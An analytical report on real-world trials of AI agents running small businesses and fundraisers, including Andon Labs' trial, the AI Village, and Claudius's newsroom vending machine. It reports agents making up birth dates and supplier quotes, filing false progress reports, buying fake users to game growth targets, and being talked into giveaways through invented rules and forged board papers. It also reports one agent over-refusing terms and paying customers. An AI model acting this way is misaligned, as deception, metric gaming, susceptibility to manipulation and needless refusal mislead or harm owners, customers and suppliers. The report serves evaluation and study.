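Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service. Accepting them commits the company to a contract, and an agent may reasonably doubt that it has the authority to do that. But an online business can do very little without accepting any terms, and Andon Labs had set these businesses up to run without people.

Astra asked for human help 21 times, or about four times per business over three days. The trial allowed no help, so each request could hold up the work. Asking could be useful in an ordinary company, where a new employee might well ask more questions than that and many owners would gladly answer four to know what they had agreed to. An owner could avoid most such requests by stating in the system prompt which kinds of terms the agent may accept and how large a commitment it may make.

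Astra also applied the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. One of Faisal's examples is a Santa actor who was available within the 24 hours, though Faisal doesn't make clear whether the actor wanted to buy something or to perform for Astra's customers. Either way, Astra seems to have treated the risk of missing the deadline as a certainty.

Neon, by contrast, completed tasks that the other two models passed to a human, which made it the most independent of the three, but it also promised customers things it did not yet have. A seller can honestly take payment before buying the goods, as Claudius did in the second phase of Project Vend and as many small shops do, but it is dishonest to present an uncertain delivery as certain. Both Neon and Astra could have told the customer that the order still needed confirming and offered a full refund if it fell through.

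Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Fable refused, calling it "a false statement about identity." A website usually asks for a date of birth to check that an adult is responsible for the account. An agent has no birth date, so it can answer truthfully only if a real person has agreed to take responsibility for the account and supplied their own. The invented dates could also harm the business later, because a company that discovers a false identity may close the account and hold any money in it.

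The least scrupulous model here also lost the most money. This is only partly reassuring, because Neon's two false dates and rash promises probably did not cause its losses, though they did not prevent them either. Fable refused to enter a false date and still made nearly all the sales, so such a refusal evidently does not prevent an agent from finding customers.

### What three days can show

Five of the 15 businesses had at least one paying customer within 77 hours. By comparison, the seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' August trial earned nothing in about the same time, and Saul gained five users for its app but no revenue. Newer models may explain some of the difference, but the trials also had different rules and budgets. Andon Labs' ban on unsolicited messages may have helped its agents as well as protecting strangers, because it steered the agents towards advertising that people had some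 reason to click on.

The three models rank in the same order by median loss as by average loss, so the order does not depend on one unusually bad business. The median loss was $64 for Astra, $134 for Fable and $273 for Neon. With only five businesses per model, though, the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. Same Day Funeral Programs accounts for half of Fable's total loss, and without it Fable's average loss per business falls from $203 to $128.

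The trial's timing also makes its three days of sales an unreliable guide to what either product would earn in a year. The trial began on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest days of the year for online shopping in the United States, and ended before the weekend. More people than usual were looking for presents, but more companies were also paying to advertise to them. A Santa business can expect strong demand in early December and almost none in January, whereas builders need permits all year.

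Almost any new business would look unprofitable after 77 hours. It pays for its website and first advertisements right away, but customers may take days to decide. Even a successful agent in Vending-Bench 2 would probably show a loss at that point, because it would have paid for its first stock and might not have received it yet. Early advertisements also tend to be inefficient. Advertisers usually start with several versions and drop the ones that fail, and Google's automated bidding works better once it has a record of which clicks led to purchases. However, a few of the 12 sales could still have been refunded after the trial ended.

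Andon Labs concludes that frontier models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The first claim is clearly true of these businesses over these three days. The evidence that models are getting close is strongest for Rescheck Desk, which needed two more orders to cover its costs, excluding computing. It is weak for Neon, which would have needed about 11 more sales as large as its only one. A run of several months with the same models would be a much better test, because an agent would have time to drop a bad product and apply what it had learned to the next one.

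### A $100 business run in public

Running Unattended, a small business operated by an agent named Tally, has more time but far less money. Tally has a $100 prepaid card and 60 days to earn $10,000. The anonymous owner opened the accounts, including those an AI cannot legally open, and then stepped back. This avoids the birth-date problem that Neon and Fable had. The rules prohibit spam, fake reviews and pretending that a person runs the business.

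Tally works in scheduled sessions a few times a day and remembers only what it has saved in text files. It decided to sell a $39 guide to running an agent this way, with templates and weekly reports on how the business is doing. By the evening of the second day, it had earned and spent nothing. Its website had 24 visitors that day, and none had signed up for the free newsletter.

Tally looks very unlikely to reach its target this way. To take in $10,000, it would have to sell 257 copies of the guide, or more than four a day. At a conversion rate of 4%, that would take about 6,400 visitors. At 24 visitors a day, the website would receive 1,440 in 60 days, which would bring in about $2,250 at the same rate, or about $950 at Fable's 1.7%. Even these estimates may be too high, because early visitors to a new website are often just curious, and some may be the owner or automated programs.

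Advertising would not solve the problem either. At Fable's price per click, $100 would bring about 38 visitors. If 4% of them bought the $39 guide, Tally would get back about $59. At that conversion rate, advertising the guide makes money only if each click costs less than $1.56, so Tally needs cheaper clicks, a more expensive product or free publicity. It has been seeking publicity by replying to people on the social network Bluesky and listing the business on a site for start-ups.

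Tally's choice of product also made it harder to find customers. People are most likely to buy a guide to running an automated business from a business that makes money, and Tally's had made none. A customer might also get much of the advice from a chatbot, which would probably have disqualified the guide from Andon Labs' trial. Tally found another AI-run business that sold similar kits and still reported no revenue after about 200 days. This is only one example, but it is a more useful warning than two days without a sale.

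Tally recorded the discovery as evidence against its plan. It decided not to change the plan on the second day, but listed alternatives to consider by day 14. This was sensible with 58 days left, provided it rereads the note. When Tally checked its saved notes, they were 218 lines long and contained two errors.

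## Raising money for charity and selling goods in a group of agents

Unlike Tally, which had almost nobody to sell its guide to, the agents in AI Digest's AI Village had viewers before they had anything to offer, because AI Digest streams everything they do on its website.

The idea came from Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, who suggested giving 100 agents a computer each and letting the public watch. AI Digest, a project of the nonprofit Sage Future, tried it with four agents in April 2025 and ran them for about two hours each weekday. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the agents operate their computers by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click or what to type. Each agent has a Google account and writes its own file of memories, which it has to shorten when the file gets too long. The agents share a group chat, and for most of the Village's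 first months viewers could write in it too.

### The 2025 fundraiser

On 2 April 2025, AI Digest asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as they could. GPT-4o favoured the World Wildlife Fund, according to AI Digest's *GPT-4o's Story*. But the group looked at estimates from GiveWell, which compares how much good charities do per dollar, and chose Helen Keller International the same day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that the charity's vitamin A supplements could save a life for $3,500. The agents later added Malaria Consortium for European donors who could not give to an American charity.

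Some of this detail comes from AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, a Village goal page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote its summary, and newer Claude models wrote some later summaries. AI Digest warns that these summaries may contain mistakes.

The agents divided the work by social media platform, and AI Digest replaced three of the original four as newer models came out.

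| Model | Time in the fundraiser | Main contribution | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Throughout | Donation page, Twitter account, press release | Tried to email donors at an invented address |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Until 24 April | Attempted much the same tasks | Could not set up a donation page |
| o1 | Until 16 April | Comments on Reddit | Reddit suspended its account |
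| GPT-4o | Until 15 April | Very little | Kept pausing itself |
| GPT-4.1 | From 15 April | Documents that nobody used | Wrote false reports of other agents' work |
| o3 | From 16 April | Images for social media | Struggled to share them |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | From 24 April | A way round the file-sharing problem | Stopped to give maths lessons in Spanish |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Twitter account was the only social media campaign that lasted. Its most popular posts were a parody in which executives of a mosquito company panic about donations to malaria prevention.

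The fundraiser ended on 9 May with $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for Malaria Consortium, a total of $1,984 against a target of $7,000. In their last appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, the agents wrote that vitamin A supplements cost about $1 per child per year and that $100 would protect about 67 children. At that price, $100 would protect about 100 children. The agents had probably divided by $1.50, the price they gave for a round of malaria medicine.

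### Forms, files and documents

The agents lost many hours to routine office tasks. Several typed an email's subject into the recipient field and its message into the subject field. o1 drafted an email asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet to confirm the donation page's address, although the two shared a chat, and then saved the draft without sending it. When agents shared files through Google Drive, the other agents got a "Page Not Found" error. Gemini 2.5 Pro eventually shared an image with the others through LimeWire instead.

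Even a more capable agent might have wasted time on coordination documents. In *The AI Village*, a summer 2025 interview from The Cognitive Revolution, Binksmith recalls that the agents kept writing Google Docs for colleagues they could have messaged. When he pointed this out, the agents banned Google Docs and switched to LibreOffice, whose files stayed on their own computers, where no other agent could read them. Binksmith thinks the mention of Google accounts in their prompt encouraged the habit, and that they were also imitating human professionals.

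Viewers also distracted the agents with requests for a four-day itinerary for Warsaw, a video game and a round of Wordle, and the agents usually obliged. Until day 35, the agents mistakenly believed that they were all using the same computer.

On the last day, both Twitter accounts were suspended or inaccessible, and only o3 could open the spreadsheet with the latest figures. The agents eventually posted everything in the chat, which they could have done from the start.

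Some of these failures came from how AI Digest set up the test. Tekofsky acknowledges in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that an agent might send email easily through a direct tool yet struggle to operate Gmail with a mouse. An owner who gives an agent direct tools for email and files can avoid many of these problems, but will still have to watch for documents piling up.

### How much the agents raised per hour

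AI Digest has published two durations for the fundraiser. Tekofsky gives 30 days at about two hours a day, or 60 hours, while the goal page lists 38 days and 66 "agent hours". Weekends explain most of the difference in days, since 2 April to 9 May is 38 calendar days but only 28 weekdays.

The label "agent hours" is misleading. Four agents working two hours a day for 28 days would have put in 224 hours, so the 66 must be the time the Village was running. AI Digest uses the label the same way for later goals. It lists 15 agent hours, regardless of the number of agents, for a week in September when the Village ran for three hours a day.

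Four agents running for 66 hours makes 264 agent-hours, so they raised $7.52 per agent-hour. Using Tekofsky's figure of 60 hours, the rate is $8.27. Neither rate subtracts the inference cost, and both are averages rather than any one agent's rate. Tekofsky credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with most of the money. If it had raised all of it, its rate would have been about $30 an hour.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet may not deserve all of that credit. Both donation pages had "claude-sonnet" in their web addresses, so a donor persuaded by another agent would still have given through a Claude page. It was also the only agent present throughout. The fairest comparison is with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which attempted the same tasks alongside it for three weeks and got much less done.

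### The merchandise contest

On 26 June 2025 AI Digest asked the agents to each open a merchandise shop and compete to make the most profit by mid-July. The contestants were Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They mostly used Printful, a company that prints and ships each item after a customer orders it, so they didn't need to buy stock. They had no money for advertising.

Viewers almost immediately flooded the chat with invented market news, such as a 225% rise in squirrel merchandise and a presidential subsidy for Japanese bears. Gemini dropped its own design in favor of a bear T-shirt. AI Digest soon closed the chat to viewers to see what the agents would do without human advice.

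When the contest ended, Binksmith looked up the results in the Printful accounts and announced them in the chat (AI Digest, *Holiday*, 2025). These results differ from the order counts in AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, whose summary was written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Agent | Profit | Revenue | Orders in the accounts | Orders in the AI-written summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $126 | $564 | 24 | 40 |
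| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $68 | $198 | 8 | 8 |
| o3 | $39 | $111 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $22 | $106 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | $255 | $979 | 44 | 48 |

Three of the four counts in the summary are wrong, but the errors almost cancel out, so the total is nearly right. The summary probably repeats what the agents had said. Claude Opus 4 had misread its dashboard, and Binksmith suspected that o3 and Gemini had not checked their orders lately. Tekofsky's review of the year puts the agents' merchandise sales at $200, which matches neither the revenue nor the profit. Claims about an agent's sales are best checked against the seller's account, because both the agent and a summary of its work can overstate or understate them.

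Claude Opus 4 won by selling more, although it kept only 22 cents of each dollar as profit, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 34. It promoted its shop with more than 25 articles on Telegraph, a site where anyone can publish without verifying an email address. One headline described the time of day when 47% of orders came in, although the shop received only 24 orders in total. Another advertised a "mystery discount", which Opus said was 38.5%. o3 went through the checkout, found no such discount and published an article saying so. It's unclear whether the articles brought in customers or whether viewers of the stream would have found the shop anyway.

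Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed its troubles on faulty software. Human editors inserted corrections in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, Gemini's own account of the contest. Most of the supposed bugs were Gemini's misclicks, and its shop had been open for 13 days when the contest ended. Gemini was "stunned" to learn that it had sold anything.

When Printful's "Continue" button would not respond, Gemini took this for another bug and reported it to the help desk. Two days after the deadline, a viewer worked out that the form was blocking Gemini because it had priced a shirt below what Printful charges to make one. Claudius had lost money on tungsten cubes by making the same mistake.

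The practical steps of opening a shop seem to have become easier for agents since then. Claude Opus 4 made its first sale on the third working day, after being stuck for more than 75 minutes on a button that would not work because the shop's name was too long. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 took up selling merchandise as its personal goal in the Village and made a sale within 90 minutes, according to AI Digest's *Surprise‑Lab Mirror Proofs*. AI Digest has not published how much Fable 5 went on to sell or who the buyers were.

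### Whether a group did better than one agent

In the fundraiser, each extra agent mostly added another account that could be suspended and another set of documents, although several agents should in principle be able to reach more people than one. Agents kept separate records of the same donations, and when Reddit suspended o1, no other agent had a presence there.

Mistakes also spread through the group. While the agents were organising a public event after the first fundraiser, o3 mentioned a 93-person contact list that did not exist. The other agents accepted the claim, and the search for the list took more than eight hours. Binksmith explains that when one agent reports something false, the others may copy it into their memories, where it looks like any other fact. During the contest, Gemini's complaints about broken software led other agents to doubt their own computers.

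AI Digest gave some of the Village's goals to a single agent, which Tekofsky reports was typically about as effective as the whole group. She mentions only a few such experiments and gives no figures, but the result fits the fundraiser, where one agent did most of the useful work. If this holds more widely, an owner who goes from one agent to four will pay about four times as much for inference and earn little extra income.

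Unlike Clothius and Claudius in Anthropic's shop, who had separate jobs, the agents in the fundraiser shared one goal and had to keep agreeing on who would do what. They also found it hard to stop helping each other, and kept passing on technical fixes even in the merchandise contest, where only one of them could win.

### The 2026 fundraiser

In April 2026 the Village marked its first anniversary by raising money for Doctors Without Borders. AI Digest ran the models for about as many hours as the year before. The models were a year newer and more capable, but *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that they raised less money.

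| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Donations or donors | 26 | 17 |
| Average | $76 | $30 |
| Viewers in the chat | Yes | No |
| Messages to strangers | No approval needed | Only with approval |

The 2025 total of 26 supporters is the sum of 17 for one charity and 9 for the other, so it may count some people twice. Most of the 2026 money ($505) came through a page on the donation site Every.org.

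The agents called themselves a team of twelve in *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders* (gemini-3-1-pro), but the core group was smaller. Four agents signed an appeal on 10 April: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two newer models joined them near the end. In the second half of the campaign, many of the Village's other agents were in a separate chat room, playing a fantasy game they had built.

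The fundraisers produced far more campaign material than the 2025 group had, including a 29-page campaign site, two YouTube videos, a trivia game, a memory game about medical supplies, and a poem they would release when donations reached $500. According to Binksmith, running the whole Village cost about $10,000 a month in mid-2026, so even a small share of that would have exceeded the donations.

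### Why the newer agents raised less

Tekofsky gives two main reasons. Viewers could no longer write in the chat, so fewer followed along, and their interest had been the main source of donations in 2025. An AI fundraiser was also less of a novelty by 2026, when many people used agents at work.

Both reasons are plausible, but most of the drop in the total came from smaller donations. The number of donors fell by about a third, while the average donation fell by 60%. If the 17 donors of 2026 had given as much on average as those of 2025, the campaign would have raised about $1,300. People who had talked to the agents in the chat may have given more generously, or the 2025 total may have included one or two large gifts. AI Digest has not published the individual amounts, so it is impossible to tell.

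The limit on contacting strangers probably mattered too. AI Digest imposed it after agents sent unwanted emails during earlier goals. Agents must now ask permission, and Binksmith says AI Digest approves a message only if it offers substantial value to the recipient. A request for money will often fail that test. The approval tool became available on 14 April, well into the campaign, and a bug lost the first day's requests.

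The agents could still reply to people who wrote to them and contact other AIs. They contacted other AIs far too often, and Tekofsky reports that most of their promotion went to them. On ClawPrint, a blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The outreach had some success. One donor on the donation page, Claude Opus 46 Model's *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), was a person named Evan, who gave jointly with a Claude agent that had met the Village's agents online. But an AI can't donate unless a human is willing to pay, and most of ClawPrint's readers seem to have been Claude Opus.

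Kozobarich argues in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents also misjudged where to put their effort. They worried that people would not trust an AI asking for money, so they worked harder on proving that the donations were genuine than on finding donors. Their motto was "Verify the rails, not the custodians." Kozobarich accepts that they were right to make the campaign easy to check, and that the rules made outreach hard. But proof could only help with people who had already found the page, and few had. GPT-5.4 had barely ten followers on Twitter, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds the year before.

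The agents' most embarrassing error was getting their target wrong. On 10 April, they announced in *FINAL COUNTDOWN* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) that they had raised $235 from six supporters, beating the previous year's total of $232. They had found the $232 on one agent's page and mistaken it for the whole amount. Binksmith corrected them four days later, and Gemini 3.1 Pro published the true total of $1,984 in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026).

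This mistake seems to have had little effect on donations. The campaign had raised $300 when Binksmith corrected the mistake after about two weeks, and it raised another $210 in the remaining week and a half or so. Donations came in at about the same rate before and after the correction, even though staff had also urged the agents to be more creative. Aiming for $2,000 did not help agents who had no good way of reaching new people. In a business with money to spend, a wrong target could do more damage, because an agent that thinks it has succeeded may stop looking for a better approach.

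The agents responded well to criticism. A viewer called Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which the agent had assumed was impossible, and suggested that the team build a game. The viewer also complained that an automatic generator of thank-you letters felt "kinda like your lying", because the agents had not written the letters. According to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, the agents fixed such problems each time. This one attentive volunteer did part of what a chat full of viewers had done in 2025.

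### What a donation measures

Donors in the Village may have given partly to reward the agents for trying, and not only because they thought the cause deserved their money. All five messages visible on the 2026 donation page address or praise the agents, and only two mention the merits of the charity. One donor called the agents "the trailblazers of a great experiment". But people writing on a page run by AI agents will tend to address the agents, so the messages don't prove that the charity was unimportant to the donors.

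The merchandise contest is a clearer case. After it ended, viewers discovered that most of the T-shirts came in only one size, because the agents hadn't realised they had to click each size separately. One viewer had bought an extra-small shirt, which was too small to wear. Someone who pays for clothing that doesn't fit is probably buying a souvenir or supporting the seller. Tekofsky confirms that the Village's viewers were often its customers.

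Novelty alone explains the timing of the 2025 donations less well. If people had given only because the idea was new, donations should have been highest in the first week. The agents raised $257 that week, according to Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment*, and an average of about $390 a week after that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's growing Twitter following may explain the rise, which would be some evidence that it persuaded people to give. But news coverage of the first week also drew attention to the experiment, and the agents did not help build the website where people watched them.

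Nobody ran a comparison that could separate these causes. A person could run a campaign for the same charity under the same rules, and each agent could use its own donation link to let AI Digest trace where donors came from. AI Digest could also ask donors whether they would have given the money to charity anyway. This matters because the 2025 agents advertised on a forum for effective altruism, a movement whose members already give to charities such as these.

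Novelty can bring in money, but an agent cannot renew it by working harder. Whoever sets up the experiment may also benefit more than the agents' cause. In the summer of 2025, Kokotajlo announced a $100,000 donation to the AI Village, about fifty times what its agents had raised for charity. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, he values the project as a way to see what agents can do in the real world, which does not depend on their being good at fundraising.

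## Dealing with customers and suppliers who take advantage

The viewers who bought T-shirts in the AI Village mostly wished the agents well. In November 2025 Claudius, Anthropic's office shopkeeper, faced customers who wanted to see it fail. Anthropic's own employees had grown bored with tricking the agent, so the company let journalists at The Wall Street Journal try.

### The newsroom vending machine

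The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a three-week trial in which an AI agent, Claudius, ran a vending machine with $1,000 to start. Claudius took requests over Slack, chose what to buy and set the prices. The machine was a cabinet with a refrigerator bolted to its side and a touch screen for payment, and it had no locks or sensors. Joanna Stern, who wrote the article, stocked the shelves and logged what was on them.

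The first version of Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. While only a handful of people could message it, it was strict and refused to order cigarettes or a PlayStation 5. Then the newspaper let nearly 70 journalists into the Slack channel. One of them spent hours and more than 140 messages convincing Claudius of a false story about its identity and origins, until it announced a two-hour event at which everything would be free. Another told it to stop charging, citing a company rule he had made up, and Claudius set every price to zero.

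Around the same time, the agent ordered a PlayStation after all, because someone had persuaded it that the console would help with marketing. It also bought a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave everything away.

The article reports that the shop was more than $1,000 in the red at that point, but its headline says the machine lost hundreds of dollars. The newspaper later returned the PlayStation, and a refund of around $500 may explain the difference. The article gives no final balance for either version of the agent.

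Whatever the exact figure, it doesn't show how much such a machine would lose in ordinary trading, because these customers were trying to break it. Stern had to approve every purchase the first version made, presumably including the PlayStation, but was writing an article about the experiment and had little reason to block it. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the test, also told the newspaper that the model had fewer guardrails than those Anthropic offers its users.

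### A forged board decision

After a week, Anthropic switched to a second version of Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It could place orders of up to $80 without approval, and it reported to Seymour Cash, the manager agent from Anthropic's own shop. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius turned down price cuts and special requests again.

Then the journalist behind the first giveaway produced forged corporate papers. According to them, the shop's mission included fun for the newspaper's employees, and its board had suspended both Seymour's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius warned Seymour that the board notes looked fabricated and called them an attempt at fraud. Seymour answered that its authority stood until one of four named colleagues confirmed the meeting. But after the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the board's supposed decision,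 and everything was free again.

The agents recognised the forgery and rightly decided to change nothing until someone confirmed the story, but they didn't stick to that decision. Being better at spotting fraud would therefore not have saved the shop. Seymour's check was also weaker than it looked, because the four people it named all seem to have been newsroom colleagues, and one was probably the journalist who had invented the company rule.

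Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius started giving in to people because its context window filled up. As conversations accumulate, the original instructions make up less and less of what the model reads, and it may lose track of them. That fits the first version, which held firm until the channel opened to everyone. But opening the channel also meant that far more people were trying to take advantage of the agent. If an agent had a 97% chance of resisting each person, and 70 people tried independently, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one succeeded. The results of the newsroom trial fit both explanations.

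### False votes and illegal onions

Anthropic's employees had already found similar weaknesses. During a vote on the new manager agent's name, one employee told Claudius that everyone in their part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. Anthropic reports that Claudius believed this without evidence. Someone then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive. The project's staff had to take the post back and give it to Seymour.

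Other requests involved no lie but would have broken the law. An engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The engineer would buy the onions directly from a supplier, and the shop would pay the difference if the price had risen or collect it if the price had fallen. If onions had risen to $1 a pound, the shop would have owed $140 without having sold anything. Another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law, bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan.

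Claudius made a different legal mistake when an employee reported seeing people take things from the refrigerator without paying. It offered to message the thieves, although it didn't know who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague objected that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, it replied that the chief executive would have had to approve the hire anyway.

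The agents dropped both illegal plans after a single remark from a colleague about the law. That is encouraging, but Anthropic does not report that either agent looked the law up. An agent that takes a colleague's word without checking may be talked out of a sensible policy just as easily.

Some customers took advantage of agents without making a false claim. Andon Labs' 2025 safety report describes an agent at another office machine that agreed to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 after the customer "corrected" its arithmetic. The agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. On those terms, the shop received nothing and owed him $48,987 in goods, after deducting $13 for his other orders.

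Those machines stood in the offices of AI and technology companies, where Andon Labs counted several attempts a day to fool each deployment. The Stockholm café, which serves the public, had a milder version of the same problem. In his 2026 talk, Petersson showed that the café lost about $6,000, before fixed costs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ran it. Andon Labs wrote that the model had over-ordered and "was easy to fool". It did not say how much of the loss each problem caused, but the unwanted food and supplies could account for much of it.

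### Refusing a supplier's first price

An agent can also lose money to its suppliers. In Vending-Bench 2, it has to work out for itself which ones overcharge or switch the goods.

Whether an agent accepts a supplier's first price matters a great deal in a business with such small margins. Suppose a supplier quotes $1.50 for a can of soda that the agent could get for 50 to 60 cents and sell for $2. If the agent accepts, it makes 50 cents a can and has to sell 1,460 cans to cover the year's machine fee of $730. If it holds out for 55 cents, it makes $1.45 a can and has to sell only 504. The agent also has to know roughly what a can should cost. Otherwise, it might consider a reduction to $1.20 a success, although that is still more than twice the going price.

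Gemini 3 Pro dealt well with suppliers. In Sherwood News' *Gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning*, Andon Labs says the model knew what to expect from a wholesaler and kept bargaining, or looking elsewhere, until it got a reasonable offer. It finished the year with $5,478, the best result at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, and Andon Labs says this was because it trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business.

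Claude Opus 4.6 bargained hard too, but dishonestly. It offered to buy everything from one supplier, more than 500 units a month, in return for its best bulk price. The supplier offered a discount, and according to the business magazine Inc., the model replied that other distributors were quoting 70 cents to $1 for cans and 50 to 80 cents for chips. Andon Labs found that the model had made these quotes up. The website Claude World reports that the model got a 40% price cut by claiming to be an exclusive customer, though it was buying from competitors and placed only one more order with that supplier.

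A cut of that size would bring the $1.50 can down to 90 cents. But a real wholesaler might have asked for a signed commitment first. Chen and colleagues criticize the use of suppliers played by a language model because they may reward promises no real company would accept, and that criticism applies here. Agents also don't need to lie to buy well, since GPT-6 Astra earned nearly twice as much as Opus 4.6 and Andon Labs never caught it lying to a supplier.

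### Training an agent to be less obliging

Anthropic blames Claudius's discounts on its training to be helpful. That training may also explain why Claudius believed false claims, since an assistant that tries to satisfy whoever writes to it will tend to believe them. Anthropic says better prompts helped with the discounts, though customers were also getting tired of asking.

Changing the model's training had a clearer effect, which became visible when Anthropic reversed the change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety and performance report released with the model, says that the previous model, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misconduct, so it left the training out of Opus 4.8.

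Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, but much easier to cheat. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the newer model sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

At the maximum reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 finished the simulated year with $2,992 on average, against $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Part of that gap has causes other than the missing training. Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 at this setting, so the scaffold had to condense its history more than twice as often, and Andon Labs thinks it lost more information as a result. At the lower "High" setting, where it wrote about as much as Opus 4.7 had at maximum, Opus 4.8 made $5,787. The extra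 reasoning does not explain the remaining shortfall of about $5,150. Opus 4.8 also often left its machine mostly empty, and the two models may differ in other ways, but the missing training is the most likely single cause.

E-Commerce Bench supports this reading, because Opus 4.7 was the best of its 18 models at both bargaining and avoiding fraud. Training can evidently make an agent harder to exploit, but keeping it honest as well is more difficult. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it was working on training that would achieve both. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, released soon afterwards, told a supplier about a lower rival quote that did not exist.

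### Checking who is asking

At first, Andon Labs' software identified Slack users to the agent only by name. Someone noticed this and copied an Andon Labs employee's profile. The agent then agreed to resell MacBooks for $5 each, but it never bought any because a person still had to make the final purchase.

The obvious fix is to show the agent a unique account number as well as the name, so that it can tell apart two people with the same name. This would defeat the copied profile, but an account number only shows which account sent a message, not whether the message is true. It would not have exposed the journalist's forged papers, because she posted them under her own name.

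To guard against claims like hers, an owner could tell the agent that changes to its goals or its manager arrive only through a channel customers cannot write to, and that it should ignore any others, however official they look. Seymour came close when it demanded confirmation, but the confirmation had to come from people in the same newsroom. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has reported testing such a rule.

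Human approval of purchases worked for the MacBooks, and Andon Labs planned to keep it for high-stakes actions until its agents could withstand such tricks. But it depends on the approver wanting to protect the business, and Stern had little reason to. Approving purchases also doesn't protect goods already in stock, because an agent that can set prices can give them all away.

### Taking prices out of the conversation

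Claudius both talked to customers and set the prices, so customers who persuaded it got discounts. Anthropic then required a second agent, Seymour, to approve financial decisions. In the newsroom, this worked for a while, then failed because Claudius passed the forged claims on to Seymour. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. A second agent is more likely to help if it sees the costs and the proposed price but not the customer's claims.

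Ordinary software could go further and reject any price below what the shop paid, whatever the agent had agreed to. The simulated suppliers in E-Commerce Bench already follow fixed rules like this, so nobody can talk them into selling at a loss. The shop would be less flexible, because the agent would have to ask a person before selling leftover sandwiches below cost at the end of the day. That seems acceptable if even one customer is willing to send the agent 140 messages.

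## Keeping the agent honest and within the law

The journalists in the newsroom lied to Claudius to get free goods. In other trials, the agents themselves lied or pestered strangers, usually under instructions that covered only growth or profit. In July and August 2026, Bottleneck Labs ran the two trials in which this behavior most annoyed real people.

### Twenty-four hours to grow an app

Saul, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had 24 hours to expand GutCheck, a toilet diary for people with irritable bowel syndrome. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* gives the prompt as "Grow this business as much as possible, now." The full version, which appears in Chinese in 褚's (2026) article *GPT-5.6当老板*, was much harsher. According to it, this was the company's last test, and the company would close for good unless revenue and user numbers rose significantly. Neither money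 left in the bank nor anything that happened after the deadline would count.

Saul started well. It checked the cash, the users and the subscriptions, found parts of the app to improve, and decided that finding users was a better use of its time than writing code. But bot detection then kept it from posting on Reddit and on Product Hunt, a site for launching new products, and login errors kept it from advertising through Apple or Meta.

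So Saul decided to buy users. It opened an account with TestFi, a service that supplies app testers, and ordered 50 for $99.50. It also gave the testers an incentive to pay for GutCheck, so the company would have been paying people to become its customers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a measured number without achieving what it is supposed to stand for. Saul's cards did not work, so it spent three hours persuading TestFi by email to accept a bank transfer. The trial ended before any testers arrived.

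Saul's balance fell by $99.50, from $350 to $250.50, so the testers account for everything it spent, and the five users it gained came from somewhere else. One likely source is the patients' forum, where Saul had asked the founder for permission before promoting the app.

The agent was less polite to people who had signed up to try early versions of GutCheck, and sent them a great many emails. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, starting with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year and ending with a free app. That gave up revenue, one of the two figures in its instructions, to improve the other.

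Readers quoted by 褚 objected that the prompt practically rewarded cheating, because an agent that must spend its money by a deadline and faces no consequences afterwards has every reason to buy users. Others answered that Saul could have reported that the target could not be met. They have the better argument about honesty, since the prompt contained no instruction to use fake users. But the objectors are right that an owner who writes such a prompt should expect this kind of cheating.

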